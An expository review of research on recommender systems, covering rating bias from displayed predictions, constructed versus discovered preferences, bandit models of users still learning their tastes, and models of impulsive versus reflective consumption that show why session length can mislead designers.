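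The error then spreads to other users. Suppose everyone would rate the documentary 3 if they saw no prediction, and the recommender predicts the average of all the ratings so far. After the first user reports 3.7, the second sees a prediction of 3.7 and reports about 3.25. After ten users, the average is still about 3.17. If predictions didn't influence ratings, the first user's rating would have corrected the error at once.

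In this example the error eventually fades, because every user's rating is closer to 3 than the prediction was. Errors can last longer in real recommenders, because they also decide what people see. If the recommender had started by predicting 1 star for the documentary, few people would have watched it and corrected the prediction.

Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, simulated this process over many rounds. The biased ratings made predictions less accurate over time, and simulated users ended up with less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionately more harm than small ones. The researchers also found that designers probably cannot remove the bias using only the old ratings. A recorded rating of 3.7 stars looks the same whether the user thought the film was worth 3.7 or would have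 given it 3 but saw a high prediction.

The size of the damage in real services is still uncertain. The simulations depend on how people respond to predictions over time, while most experiments measure one response shortly after one prediction. The response also may not be a fixed fraction of the prediction's error. Some researchers suspect that people move their own ratings towards a predicted rating that seems plausible but away from one that seems absurd.

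### The case that preferences are constructed

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Paul Slovic set out this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Much of his evidence came from preference reversals, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported in 1971.

Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of gambles like these:

- A 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
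- A 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safer gamble and the riskier one both pay just under $4 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Among 173 participants in one experiment, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. If a person has one ranking of the two gambles, and choosing and pricing both measure it, she should put the higher price on the gamble she chooses. Slovic's explanation is that the question affects what people attend to. When they name a price, they start from the amount they could win, and when they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning.

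The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion had caused the preference reversals. They ran new experiments in 1979 to rule out these explanations, and the reversals persisted. This is strong evidence because they had set out to discredit the effect. Similarly, a recommender may infer one ranking of films from a person's star ratings and a different one from the same person's choices between films.

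*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) describes how people might build their preferences as they choose. People have limited attention, so they use different shortcuts for different choices. A shopper might compare two phones feature by feature, or reject every phone above a certain price and take the first one left. Her shortcut depends on how many phones there are, how the shop displays them, and whether she wants to save effort or make a choice she can easily justify. Different shortcuts can lead her to different phones. Bettman and colleagues don't claim that all preferences arise this way. People who know a product well may simply remember what they like.

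The "coherent arbitrariness" experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) suggest that people can invent a value and then behave consistently with it. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy.

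Students with numbers in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than students with numbers in the bottom half, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Both groups still valued the products sensibly relative to each other, offering more for the keyboard than for a trackball and more for the better of two wines. A researcher who saw only one group's offers would have thought they looked like the offers of people with well-defined preferences.

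The students might have been unsure what a keyboard usually costs, so the researchers ran a second experiment with something that has no market price. They played people an unpleasant noise through headphones and asked how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Before answering, some people considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents, and others considered 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for about 60. Everyone had just heard the noise, so they weren't missing information about it. Both groups asked for more money to hear it for longer.

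Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these results. Bergman and colleagues (2010) again found that arbitrary numbers affected what people would pay for products, though less so for people who scored higher on a cognitive ability test. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for ordinary products and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

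Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. The average effect was moderate, and smaller than in the original experiments. Random numbers had less influence than numbers that might be informative. Recommender users have some reason to think that a predicted rating is informative, so the large shifts that Adomavicius and colleagues report are weaker evidence that tastes are arbitrary than equally large shifts from a social security number would be.

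Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) offer a more specific account of how people construct preferences, called query theory. They propose that people value a thing by asking themselves a series of questions about it, and that answering the earlier questions makes answers to the later ones harder to recall. They tested this on the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more money for a mug they own than they would give up to get the same mug. Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, while people without one thought first of reasons to prefer the money. When the researchers made each group consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap in valuations disappeared.

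A service that asks "What did you love about this film?" just before it asks for a rating might therefore get a higher rating than one that asks about the film's faults. But query theory is consistent with people having preferences from the start. The owner and the non-owner might both have stable opinions about mugs and recall different ones.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott later argued that people do have consistent preferences, which they discover through practice. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) describes three stages. At first, people facing an unfamiliar choice act impulsively and make many errors. With repetition, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want. Finally, they learn to anticipate that other people will act sensibly. On this view, many laboratory anomalies come from people still at the first stage.

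Evidence on the endowment effect fits the hypothesis better than one might expect. Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave people training, paid practice and anonymity before asking them to value mugs, and found no gap between owners' and non-owners' valuations. At a sports card market, List (2003) gave each participant one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership doesn't affect people's preferences, about half of them should swap. Nearly half of the professional dealers did, but only about a quarter of the ordinary collectors did.

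List's result could reflect selection rather than experience, because people who feel less attached to objects may be more likely to become dealers. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) used Plott and Zeiler's procedures, including the training, and again found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lotteries.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) tested more directly whether feedback helps. They used the Allais paradox, in which many people choose a sure gain over a larger risky one but switch when both become proportionally less likely. This reversal violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Participants made such choices repeatedly, and some saw the outcome of each gamble after choosing. Their choices moved towards the standard theory, more than those of participants who could only think about the problem.

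Plott would predict this, but the participants might have been learning a rule for gambling. Film tastes may work differently, since no outcome shows a viewer that she should have preferred another film. She has only her own reaction, which she has to remember and interpret.

People's valuations can also become more stable without their discovering what they prefer. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) compared Plott's hypothesis that people discover their preferences through experience with the "shaping hypothesis" that people adjust their valuations towards the prices they see. They had people trade lotteries in repeated auctions and found that bids tended to move towards the previous market price. If people were only discovering their own preferences, a price set by others shouldn't have had this effect. Similarly, a user whose ratings become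 more regular as she uses a recommender might be learning her own taste or adjusting it to what the software recommends.

People can also stay wrong about their own tastes. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2020) models people who learn their tastes by consuming things. Trying something new means giving up a familiar option, so a person who wrongly expects to dislike an item may never try it. Her choices then become stable even though she is still mistaken, as when a user keeps avoiding slow documentaries that she would enjoy.

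Kahneman and Snell (1992) tested how well people predict changes in their own tastes. Participants ate the same small serving of a food, such as plain yogurt, every day for about a week, and predicted at the start how their liking for it would change. Their predictions had little or no correlation with the changes they later reported. The study was small and the task was difficult, since few people have practice at predicting how they will feel about a food after eating it every day for a week. The MovieLens users predicted their ratings much better, at least for the films they went on to watch.

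### Separating noise, ignorance and construction

Asking people again is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. A better test would give two randomly chosen groups different starting numbers, then give both the same experience and track their answers.

| If people have… | Repeated answers should… | Groups that started with different numbers should… |
|---|---|---|
| A stable, known taste plus noise | Scatter around one average | Have the same average throughout, apart from effects on how they use the scale |
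| A taste they don't yet know | Change as they gain experience | Start apart and converge, if they try enough items |
| No taste beforehand | Depend on how they formed their first answer | Stay apart, unless something else pulls them together |

The re-rating studies are the best evidence that people have stable tastes but report them with some noise. Hill and colleagues could predict a user's film ratings from other people's with a correlation of 0.62, which would be hard if users answered at random. But the users had already seen these films and chosen to rate them, while a recommender mostly has to predict reactions to films that users haven't seen.

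Kahneman and Snell's results are the clearest case of people not knowing their own tastes, because participants had definite reactions that they had failed to predict. Participants in van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment improved with feedback. They may also have been learning to act on preferences they already had, although they would have improved in the same way if they were learning a rule.

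The noise experiment by Ariely and colleagues comes closest to showing that people had no value beforehand. In a further experiment, they gave people a series of different starting prices, and the first price still influenced answers after people had seen the others, as one would expect if the first answer created the preference. But the basic effect was much smaller when other researchers repeated it, so this result is weak evidence on its own. Preference reversals are far more reliable, but they show only that choosing and pricing produce different rankings. The person may have no single ranking, or she may have one that pricing distorts.

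The experiments with displayed predictions can't separate the three explanations because, although they show people different numbers at the start, they usually stop after one rating. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has checked whether the shift in ratings lasts even a day. If two groups saw different predictions for slow documentaries and still rated them differently after watching a dozen, construction would become a much more plausible explanation than ignorance.

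## What can a recommender learn from a user who is still discovering their tastes?

A user who is still discovering her tastes has a ranking but can learn it only by trying things. Her requests reflect what she has learned so far, so a recommender that treats them as settled tastes may misjudge her. It may also keep her from learning more, because it decides much of what she tries. Researchers use bandit models to calculate how much she loses and which recommenders could prevent that.

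### Bandits and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the chooser learns the average reward of each option, called an arm, only by trying it. A streaming service can naturally treat each genre as an arm, since people watch many thrillers but seldom watch the same one many times.

Suppose a film gives the user a reward of 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. She would enjoy 70% of documentaries and 50% of thrillers. If she knew this, she would watch a documentary every evening and get 0.7 on average. Bandit regret is the reward she loses by not always choosing the best arm:

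R(T) = Σ<sub>k</sub> (μ* − μ<sub>k</sub>) × N<sub>k</sub>(T).

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μ<sub>k</sub> is the average reward of arm k, and N<sub>k</sub>(T) is the number of times she has chosen arm k in T rounds. After ten thrillers, her regret is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so she has missed about two enjoyable evenings, though she may never feel regret because she doesn't know what she missed.

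Anyone who starts out ignorant will have some bandit regret. The best genre can look bad after a few unlucky films, so a careful chooser keeps returning to genres that seem inferior, though less and less often. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that, on at least some problems, the regret of any strategy must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T. Several strategies achieve this rate, so their average regret per evening falls to zero. Researchers call strategies with a vanishing average regret consistent. If regret instead grows in proportion to T, the chooser's mistakes never become rare.

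### A system that sees only requests

An ordinary bandit algorithm observes the reward of each arm it tries, but a recommender often has only the user's requests or clicks. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. Each evening, the user requests a genre, the system decides which genre to play, and the user watches the film and learns whether she enjoys it. The system tries to maximize her total reward, although it observes only her requests and what it played.

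If the user already knows her tastes, the system can simply play whichever genre she has requested most often. Suppose she requests documentaries 80% of the time and, through carelessness, thrillers the other 20%. If the system grants every request, she loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 an evening, or 40 over 1,000 evenings. If it copies her most frequent request, her slips soon stop mattering. Chan and colleagues prove that her total expected regret is then at most

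Σ<sub>i</sub> (μ* − μ<sub>i</sub>) / (√f* − √f<sub>i</sub>)²,

where f<sub>i</sub> is the share of her requests that go to arm i, f* is the share that go to the best arm, and the sum covers the other arms. In this example, the limit is 0.2/(√0.8 − √0.2)² = 1, however many evenings pass. No ordinary bandit strategy can guarantee this, but here the user has already done the learning.

### How copying can lock in a mistake

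Now suppose the user is still learning her tastes. She has watched thrillers for years and knows they are worth 0.5 to her. She has never tried a documentary but would enjoy 70% of them. She requests a documentary first, out of curiosity. After that she is greedy, meaning she always requests the genre with the best average so far.

With probability 0.3, she doesn't enjoy the documentary. Her average for documentaries is then 0, which is below 0.5, so she goes back to requesting thrillers. The system now has one request for each genre. If it settles ties by her latest request, it plays a thriller. From then on, thrillers lead the count and she sees nothing else, so she never gets evidence that could change her mind, and she loses 0.2 every evening. Her long-run loss therefore averages at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 an evening.

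The loss can be higher because she may also give up after a good start. If the system grants every request, and she stays with documentaries when the averages tie, she will abandon them as soon as her failures outnumber her successes. This happens eventually with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, so the average loss is about 0.086 an evening. A system that copies her most frequent request does better in some of these cases. If she has already requested several documentaries, it will play a few more after she starts asking for thrillers, and these may win her back. After a bad first evening, she has not requested enough documentaries for this to happen.

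Chan and colleagues study a greedy learner, a user who requests whatever she has enjoyed most so far. They prove that if the system copies her most frequent request, regret (the enjoyment lost by not always choosing the best option) can grow in proportion to time. Her mistakes can sustain themselves because they determine what she tries next, whereas the slips of a user who knows her tastes don't affect later requests. Suppose one disappointing documentary leads her to request thrillers on the other 999 of 1,000 evenings. A designer who assumed that she knew her tastes would take the log as overwhelming evidence that she prefers thrillers.

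A recommender can also reach wrong conclusions quickly. In simulations, Chan and colleagues estimated the values of four arms from a user's first five requests. When they wrongly assumed that she knew her tastes, their estimates were worse than the initial guess for three of the five kinds of learner they tested.

### Scheduled exploration

The system can prevent lock-in by sometimes playing a documentary whether or not the user asks for one. Chan and colleagues propose a schedule that returns to every genre infinitely often, but on a shrinking share of evenings. On the other evenings, the system plays the genre the user has requested most often.

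In the example, the schedule only needs to include documentaries, because she already knows how much she likes thrillers. Suppose the system plays a documentary on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By evening 625, she will have seen at least 25. Even if she disliked the first, the chance that her average after 25 documentaries is still below 0.5 is about 3%. Once she starts requesting documentaries, the system takes a while to switch to them, because these requests have to outnumber all her earlier ones for thrillers. Eventually they do, and her loss per evening falls towards zero.

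The schedule reduces her enjoyment only slightly in the long run, even if documentaries turn out to be a bad choice. If she would enjoy only 30% of them, she loses an average of 0.2 enjoyable evenings each time one is scheduled. The first 10,000 evenings include 100 scheduled ones, so she loses 20 enjoyable evenings in total, or 0.002 per evening. But three of the first nine evenings are on the schedule, so a short test could make the system look worse than one that never explores.

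This repair works only if, at every stage, the user is most likely to request the genre that has gone best for her so far. Occasional random requests do no harm. But if she decides after one bad documentary that she dislikes them, and discounts every good one she sees later, no schedule will correct her requests.

### Why a poor learner can be easier to help

Chan and colleagues show that a system does not always do best with a user who learns well by herself. Suppose a user follows a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, requesting the same genre again if she enjoyed the last film and switching if she didn't. If she has a 70% chance of enjoying a documentary and a 50% chance of enjoying a thriller, she would spend 62.5% of her evenings on documentaries. On average, she would enjoy 0.075 fewer films an evening than if she always chose documentaries, and she would never improve because her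 strategy ignores everything except the latest film.

Her requests, however, reveal every reward. After the system plays a documentary, she asks for another if she enjoyed it and for a thriller if she didn't. The system can therefore reconstruct her whole history and apply the best available bandit strategy to it, so the pair can achieve the lowest possible regret. A more sensible user might request another documentary after a bad one because her average for the genre is still high, so the system could not tell what she thought of the last film.

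In simulations with four genres and 50 rounds, the system's help reduced this user's regret by about 3.75, to 3.5, which was still higher than the best unassisted learner's regret of 3.2. The table gives the average change in total reward when the system helped each kind of learner.

| How the user chooses | System models her learning correctly | System assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
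| Usually requests what has gone best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each genre as often as she thinks it likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours genres that have gone well or that she has seldom tried, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The nearly optimal learner did slightly worse with the system than alone, even when it modelled her correctly. Chan and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which found only approximately optimal systems. A system that granted her requests would have matched her performance alone. Assuming that users know their tastes made four of the five learners worse off than they were alone. When the researchers instead assumed that every user usually requests what has gone best so far, the system helped all four weaker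 learners but harmed the nearly optimal one.

A recommender can help a user only as far as her requests reveal her rewards. If she always requests thrillers, whatever her tastes, the system learns nothing about them. With four equally likely favourites, identifying the right one takes two bits of information. Chan and colleagues prove that a system that is right 90% of the time must have received at least 0.8 bits from the user's requests. In their simulations, learners whose first five requests carried more information had lower regret when assisted (correlation −0.82).

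In another setup, the system went first each evening, either choosing a film or leaving the choice to the user. When trained to help a user who was still learning her tastes, the system began by playing films from random genres, which gave her a good idea of what each genre was like. It then let her choose for a while, observed her requests, and finally played the genre she seemed to like best. Systems trained to help users who already knew their tastes skipped the random stage.

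In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) paired people with different software agents on a bandit task. Some pairs did better than either partner alone. How well an agent performed alone did not necessarily predict how well the pair would do, and working with an equally able agent could make a person do much worse. A designer who wants to help learners therefore has to test the recommender with them, because its own skill at finding the best arm is an unreliable guide.

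### Users who can say no

In the basic assistive bandit, the user watches whatever the system plays. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), she can refuse. The system recommends one genre at a time, and she finds out how much she enjoys the film only if she accepts. The system sees only whether she accepts or rejects each recommendation, and it has to identify her favourite genre with at most a probability δ of being wrong.

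The user keeps a confidence interval for each genre, which is the range of values that she considers plausible:

average<sub>i</sub> ± √(2α ln(ρn) / n<sub>i</sub>).

Here n<sub>i</sub> is the number of films she has accepted from genre i, n is the total number she has accepted, and α is her willingness to explore. ρ can change over time within fixed limits, for example as she comes to trust the system more. A genre's interval shrinks as she watches more of that genre and slowly widens as she watches others. She rejects a genre only when its whole interval lies below another genre's interval.

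Suppose α and ρ are both 1, and she has accepted 64 thrillers and 36 documentaries. Her enjoyment of thrillers averages 3.0, on a scale where films within a genre have a standard deviation of 1, so her interval for thrillers runs from about 2.6 to 3.4. If documentaries average 2.5, their interval runs from about 2.0 to 3.0, which overlaps the thriller interval, so she accepts another documentary. If they average 2.0, their interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5, which doesn't overlap, so she rejects documentaries. If α were 2, the wider intervals would overlap even in this second case, and she would accept another.

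The system learns little when a user accepts a documentary. She may love documentaries, or she may not have seen enough of them to rule them out. A rejection means that she has found another genre that seems clearly better, though the system doesn't know which. Early rejections can still be wrong, because a few documentaries she happens to dislike may be enough to put her off the genre.

Yao and colleagues designed an algorithm with two phases. The first gives the user experience. After a brief initial sweep, the system recommends one genre until she rejects it, moves on to the next, and starts again once she has rejected each of them. It doesn't drop any genre during this phase. The second phase begins when she has accepted enough films. The system then recommends whichever remaining genre she has accepted least often, permanently drops a genre as soon as she rejects it, and returns the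 last one left as its answer.

The length of the first phase depends on how often her confidence intervals are wrong. With K genres, the probability that she wrongly rejects her favourite in the second phase is at most about 2K/(ρn)<sup>α</sup>, where n is the number of films she accepted in the first and ρ takes its lowest value. To bring this down to δ, the system needs

n = (2K/δ)<sup>1/α</sup> / ρ.

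With three genres and α = ρ = 1, the recommender needs 600 acceptances to reduce its chance of error to 1%, and 6,000 to reduce it to 0.1%.

### Why near-certainty costs so much

If the system could observe rewards, the number of recommendations would grow only as log(1/δ), because the probability that an average is badly misleading shrinks exponentially with the number of rewards observed. When the system observes only acceptances and rejections, the number grows roughly as δ<sup>−1/α</sup>, which is 1/δ when α = 1. The table shows how these terms grow, leaving out constants.

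| What the system learns from | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards: log(1/δ) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 times |
| Decisions of a user with α = 1: 1/δ | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Decisions of a more adventurous user, α = 2: 1/√δ | 10 | 32 | 3.2 times |
| Decisions of a more cautious user, α = 0.5: 1/δ² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times |

No algorithm can avoid this dependence on δ. Yao and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of cases in which the user has different favourites but may give exactly the same responses. Until she has accepted enough films, identical responses are too likely for any system to keep its chance of error below δ in both cases.

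A simplified example shows where the 1/δ comes from. Suppose α = ρ = 1, the user already knows almost exactly what thrillers are worth, and documentaries are very slightly better. If her first documentary is 3 points worse than a typical thriller, she will refuse another until √(2 ln n) reaches 3, which takes about 90 accepted films. If it is 4 points worse, she will refuse until she has accepted about 3,000. During that time, she behaves just like someone who prefers thrillers.

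If her enjoyment of films follows a normal distribution, the first case has a probability of about 1 in 740 and the second about 1 in 32,000. The second is about 43 times as rare, and its wait is about 33 times as long. To make errors less likely, the system has to allow for rarer bad luck, and the waits grow almost as fast as the bad luck becomes rare. With a larger α, she gives documentaries another chance sooner. Unlike the greedy user, she always returns to them eventually, because her interval for documentaries keeps widening while she watches thrillers.

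More willingness to explore is not always better for the system. An adventurous user also takes longer to reject genres that really are worse, so the second phase takes longer. Its length grows in proportion to α, but only logarithmically with 1/δ. Simulations by Yao and colleagues show both effects. These are the average numbers of recommendations that the system needed to find the favourite among 20 genres:

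| Permitted chance of error | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,070 | 2,113 | 4,752 |
| 0.5% | 71,225 | 7,827 | 4,892 |

The theory seems to overestimate how many recommendations it takes to find a typical user's favourite. With α = 0.8 and a permitted error of 1%, the algorithm needed 29,895 recommendations to choose among 20 genres. A version with a much shorter first phase needed only 2,251 and still found the favourite in essentially every simulated problem. The worst-case result still applies, but a designer may accept the risk of failing a few unusual users to serve the others sooner.

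A standard algorithm that treated acceptances as rewards did worse than the two-phase algorithm in most simulations. With 100 genres, α = 1 and a permitted error of 1%, it found the favourite only 93% of the time and needed 27,548 recommendations, while the two-phase algorithm succeeded every time with 20,344. A modified version of the two-phase algorithm, which waited for several rejections before dropping a genre, also met its targets when users made 10% of their decisions at random.

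These numbers are large for films. Even with five genres, the two-phase algorithm needed 940 recommendations for a 1% chance of error, and the user accepted almost all of them. Few people watch that many films in several years. A user of a short-video app could watch that many videos in a few weeks, so the method suits items that take little time to try.

### Users who learn in other ways

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a much broader class of users. It describes each item by a list of features, as in matrix factorization, and gives the user a fixed weight for each feature. She doesn't know her weights and estimates them from experience. Each round, the system shows her two items and records which one she picks. She may use almost any method of learning, as long as her estimates are more accurate for items similar to ones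 she has tried. She may also be drawn to unfamiliar items or avoid them.

In the earlier example, the numbers (1, 1) describe the documentary and (1, 0) the thriller. These films differ only in the second feature, so a user who knew her tastes would pick the documentary exactly when she gave that feature a positive weight. A user who is still learning her tastes, and has seen few films with that feature, may wrongly pick the thriller. The system might then show her even fewer films with the feature, and she would remain just as unsure.

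The algorithm in this later paper by Yao and colleagues keeps track of every set of weights the user might plausibly have. Before it uses a comparison to rule out some of these sets, it calculates whether she has enough relevant experience for her choice to be informative. If not, it shows her two items that both involve the feature she knows least about, so she gains experience of it whichever she picks. Once it has a good estimate of her weights, it recommends the item that looks best.

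The system's regret depends on how quickly the user learns. Yao and colleagues use a number γ, between 0 and ½, to measure how slowly the user's errors shrink and how much her wish to explore or avoid unfamiliar items affects her choices. With d features, regret over T rounds is at most of the order d²T<sup>½+γ</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. Leaving out d and other constants, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 100 when γ = 0 and 1,000 when γ = ¼. As γ approaches ½, the bound approaches 10,000, which amounts to a constant loss every round. The system can therefore learn from a user who learns slowly, but it cannot succeed with one whose estimates never become accurate.

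Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reduce regret below the order of √T, so for users with γ close to 0, their algorithm's regret grows with T at nearly the lowest possible rate. They leave open how much better a system could do with slower learners. Their guarantee requires a catalogue large and varied enough to always contain a suitable pair of items, and a user who always picks one of the two.

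So far, the system has shared the user's goal. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies a recommender and a user who each have their own objective and are both learning. By the usual game-theoretic standard, at least one of them has regret that grows in proportion to T in the worst case. By a more lenient standard that allows for small learning errors on both sides, some algorithms can keep each one's regret to the order of T<sup>2/3</sup>, though common learning algorithms don't achieve this.

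### A fixed reward, correctly perceived

The assistive bandit, explorative user and learning user models all assume that each option has a fixed true value, or a fixed average with random variation around it. They also assume that the user perceives her reward correctly once she has consumed something. She may misjudge documentaries because she has seen too few, but she is right about how much she enjoyed the ones she has seen. The second assumption is doubtful for recommenders that display predicted ratings, since those predictions change how people rate a show they have just watched.

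Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a user who gives losses more weight than gains and exaggerates small probabilities. The system knows the form of these biases and sees which kind of outcome occurred, but not how much it is worth to her. When a risky option was better, she earned 82 alone and 84 with assistance, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unbiased learner earned 100. When a safe option was better, her bias happened to help, and assistance reduced her earnings from 161 to 159.

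A designer who tries to correct a bias also has to decide that it is one. A viewer who chooses reliably decent films over a mixture of wonderful and terrible ones might be misjudging the odds, or she might just want to avoid terrible films. The filter-bubble model by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar treats a similar aversion to risk as part of the user's preferences.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the assumption of fixed rewards with real users. Crowdworkers read 50 comics from five series and rated their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. They were randomly split into groups of 40 and 38 people, who read the same comics. One group alternated between the series, and the other read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If each series had a fixed average reward, the order should not have affected the average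 ratings.

Readers who alternated between series gave higher average ratings to three of the five: the liberal political comics (by 0.57 points), the conservative political comics (0.45) and the family comics (0.29). The differences for the other two were small and not statistically significant. The effect appeared within half an hour. People who read comics less often than daily preferred alternation in every series, while daily readers preferred to read each series in a block. This contrast is less certain than the overall effect because the subgroups had only about 20 people in each condition.

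Boredom is one possible explanation, and a reader can get bored without her ranking changing. A political comic after nine other political comics and a political comic after a family comic can be different options, but a standard bandit algorithm treats them as one arm. If it identifies her favourite series and shows nothing else, she may enjoy that series less.

In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues let 74 people choose their own comic series and assigned others to bandit algorithms. The people who chose for themselves rated the comics about 6.4 on average, and the averages for the four algorithms ranged from about 6.2 to 6.5. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory, and there is no clear sign that the algorithms found readers' tastes better than the readers did, at least over 50 comics.

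The simulated learners may also know less at the start than real users do. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that MovieLens members' forecasts for films they hadn't seen correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with at most 0.59 for the recommenders tested. A user who forecasts this well might not give up on documentaries after one bad film. However, only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts could be checked against a later rating. If someone wrongly expects to dislike documentaries and so never watches one, their forecasts for documentaries would not be among the 551.

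## What happens when a user's impulses and considered wishes conflict?

Even a user who could forecast her own ratings perfectly might not act on them. In case three, the user knows from experience that she is always glad to have watched a slow documentary, and she means to watch one tonight. She starts a thriller instead, though she isn't missing any fact about the films or herself.

In a viewing log, a conflict between a user's impulses and her considered wishes can look the same as not knowing what she likes. But a user who is still discovering her tastes has reason to keep her options open, while one who expects to act against her own wishes has reason to limit them, for instance by setting a time limit, turning off autoplay or deleting an app.

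### A session in two phases

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, so the host concludes the guest loves chips and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the guest may have been hoping the host would move the chips out of reach. A platform that infers what people want from how much they consume can make the same mistake.

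In their model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two decision-makers share control of her. The impulsive one reacts only to the item she has just seen. The reflective one looks ahead and considers what else she could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, but they mean only this contrast and not the wider psychological theory behind those names. The model has four quantities:

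- v is the average value of an item to the reflective decision-maker while her interest lasts.
- W is the outside option, the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective interest continues.
- p is the chance that an item carries her to the next one on impulse.

Kleinberg and colleagues use p for the probability that an item triggers a user's impulse to keep going. They call it "moreishness", after the word for food that is hard to stop eating. When an item triggers the impulse, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user's reflective side decides whether to continue.

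The first phase of a session lasts as long as the user's reflective interest. She wants to continue anyway during this phase, so impulse makes no difference. She sees the first item for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. She gains v and loses W on each item, so this phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

The second phase begins when her interest runs out. She would now like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. If the last item of the first phase fails to trigger it, she leaves at once. On average she sees another p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), items. They give the reflective decision-maker nothing and cost W each. Over the whole session,

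expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The user can anticipate this utility, and she opens the app only if it is positive. She doesn't have to know p or q, only how well her visits turn out on average. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that impulse continues (p) | Expected utility | Expected length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 items |
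| 0.5 | 4 | 6 items |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 items |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 items |
| Above 5/6 | Would be negative, so she stays away | 0 items |

In an example of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user wants to see five items on average, regardless of p, the probability that an item tempts her to keep watching. When p is 0.8, she sees nine on average and would rather have skipped the last four. If a designer gradually raises p, her sessions double in length and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. Their model therefore accounts for people who spend hours on a platform and then abruptly delete their accounts.

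### What session length hides

When p = 0, she sees five items and gets a utility of 5. If the designer finds content that holds her reflective interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 5/6, sessions grow to six items and her utility rises to 6. If the designer instead raises p to 0.5, sessions also grow to six items, but her utility falls to 4. Measuring only session length would make both changes look equally successful.

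The platform in this model sells no advertising and aims only to make users better off. It lengthens sessions because it assumes that people stay for as long as they benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in learned only from behaviour. A platform that earns money from attention has a further reason to raise p, but without that reason it still would not know which sessions were worthwhile.

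A designer should not always minimise p either, because the content that draws people in may also be better. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while W and q stay the same. The user's utility is 5 when p = 0, rises to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where her sessions average 14.5 items. Sessions lengthen as p rises, so longer sessions accompany higher utility only until p reaches about 0.55, after which they accompany lower utility.

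Session length can also mislead when impulse plays no part. If p = 0, v falls to 1.4 and q rises to 0.9, sessions double to ten items but utility drops from 5 to 4. This happens, for example, when someone needs one short instructional video and gets a long series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if maximising session length makes a user worse off than she could be, the chosen content must either be more moreish than the content that is best for her, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

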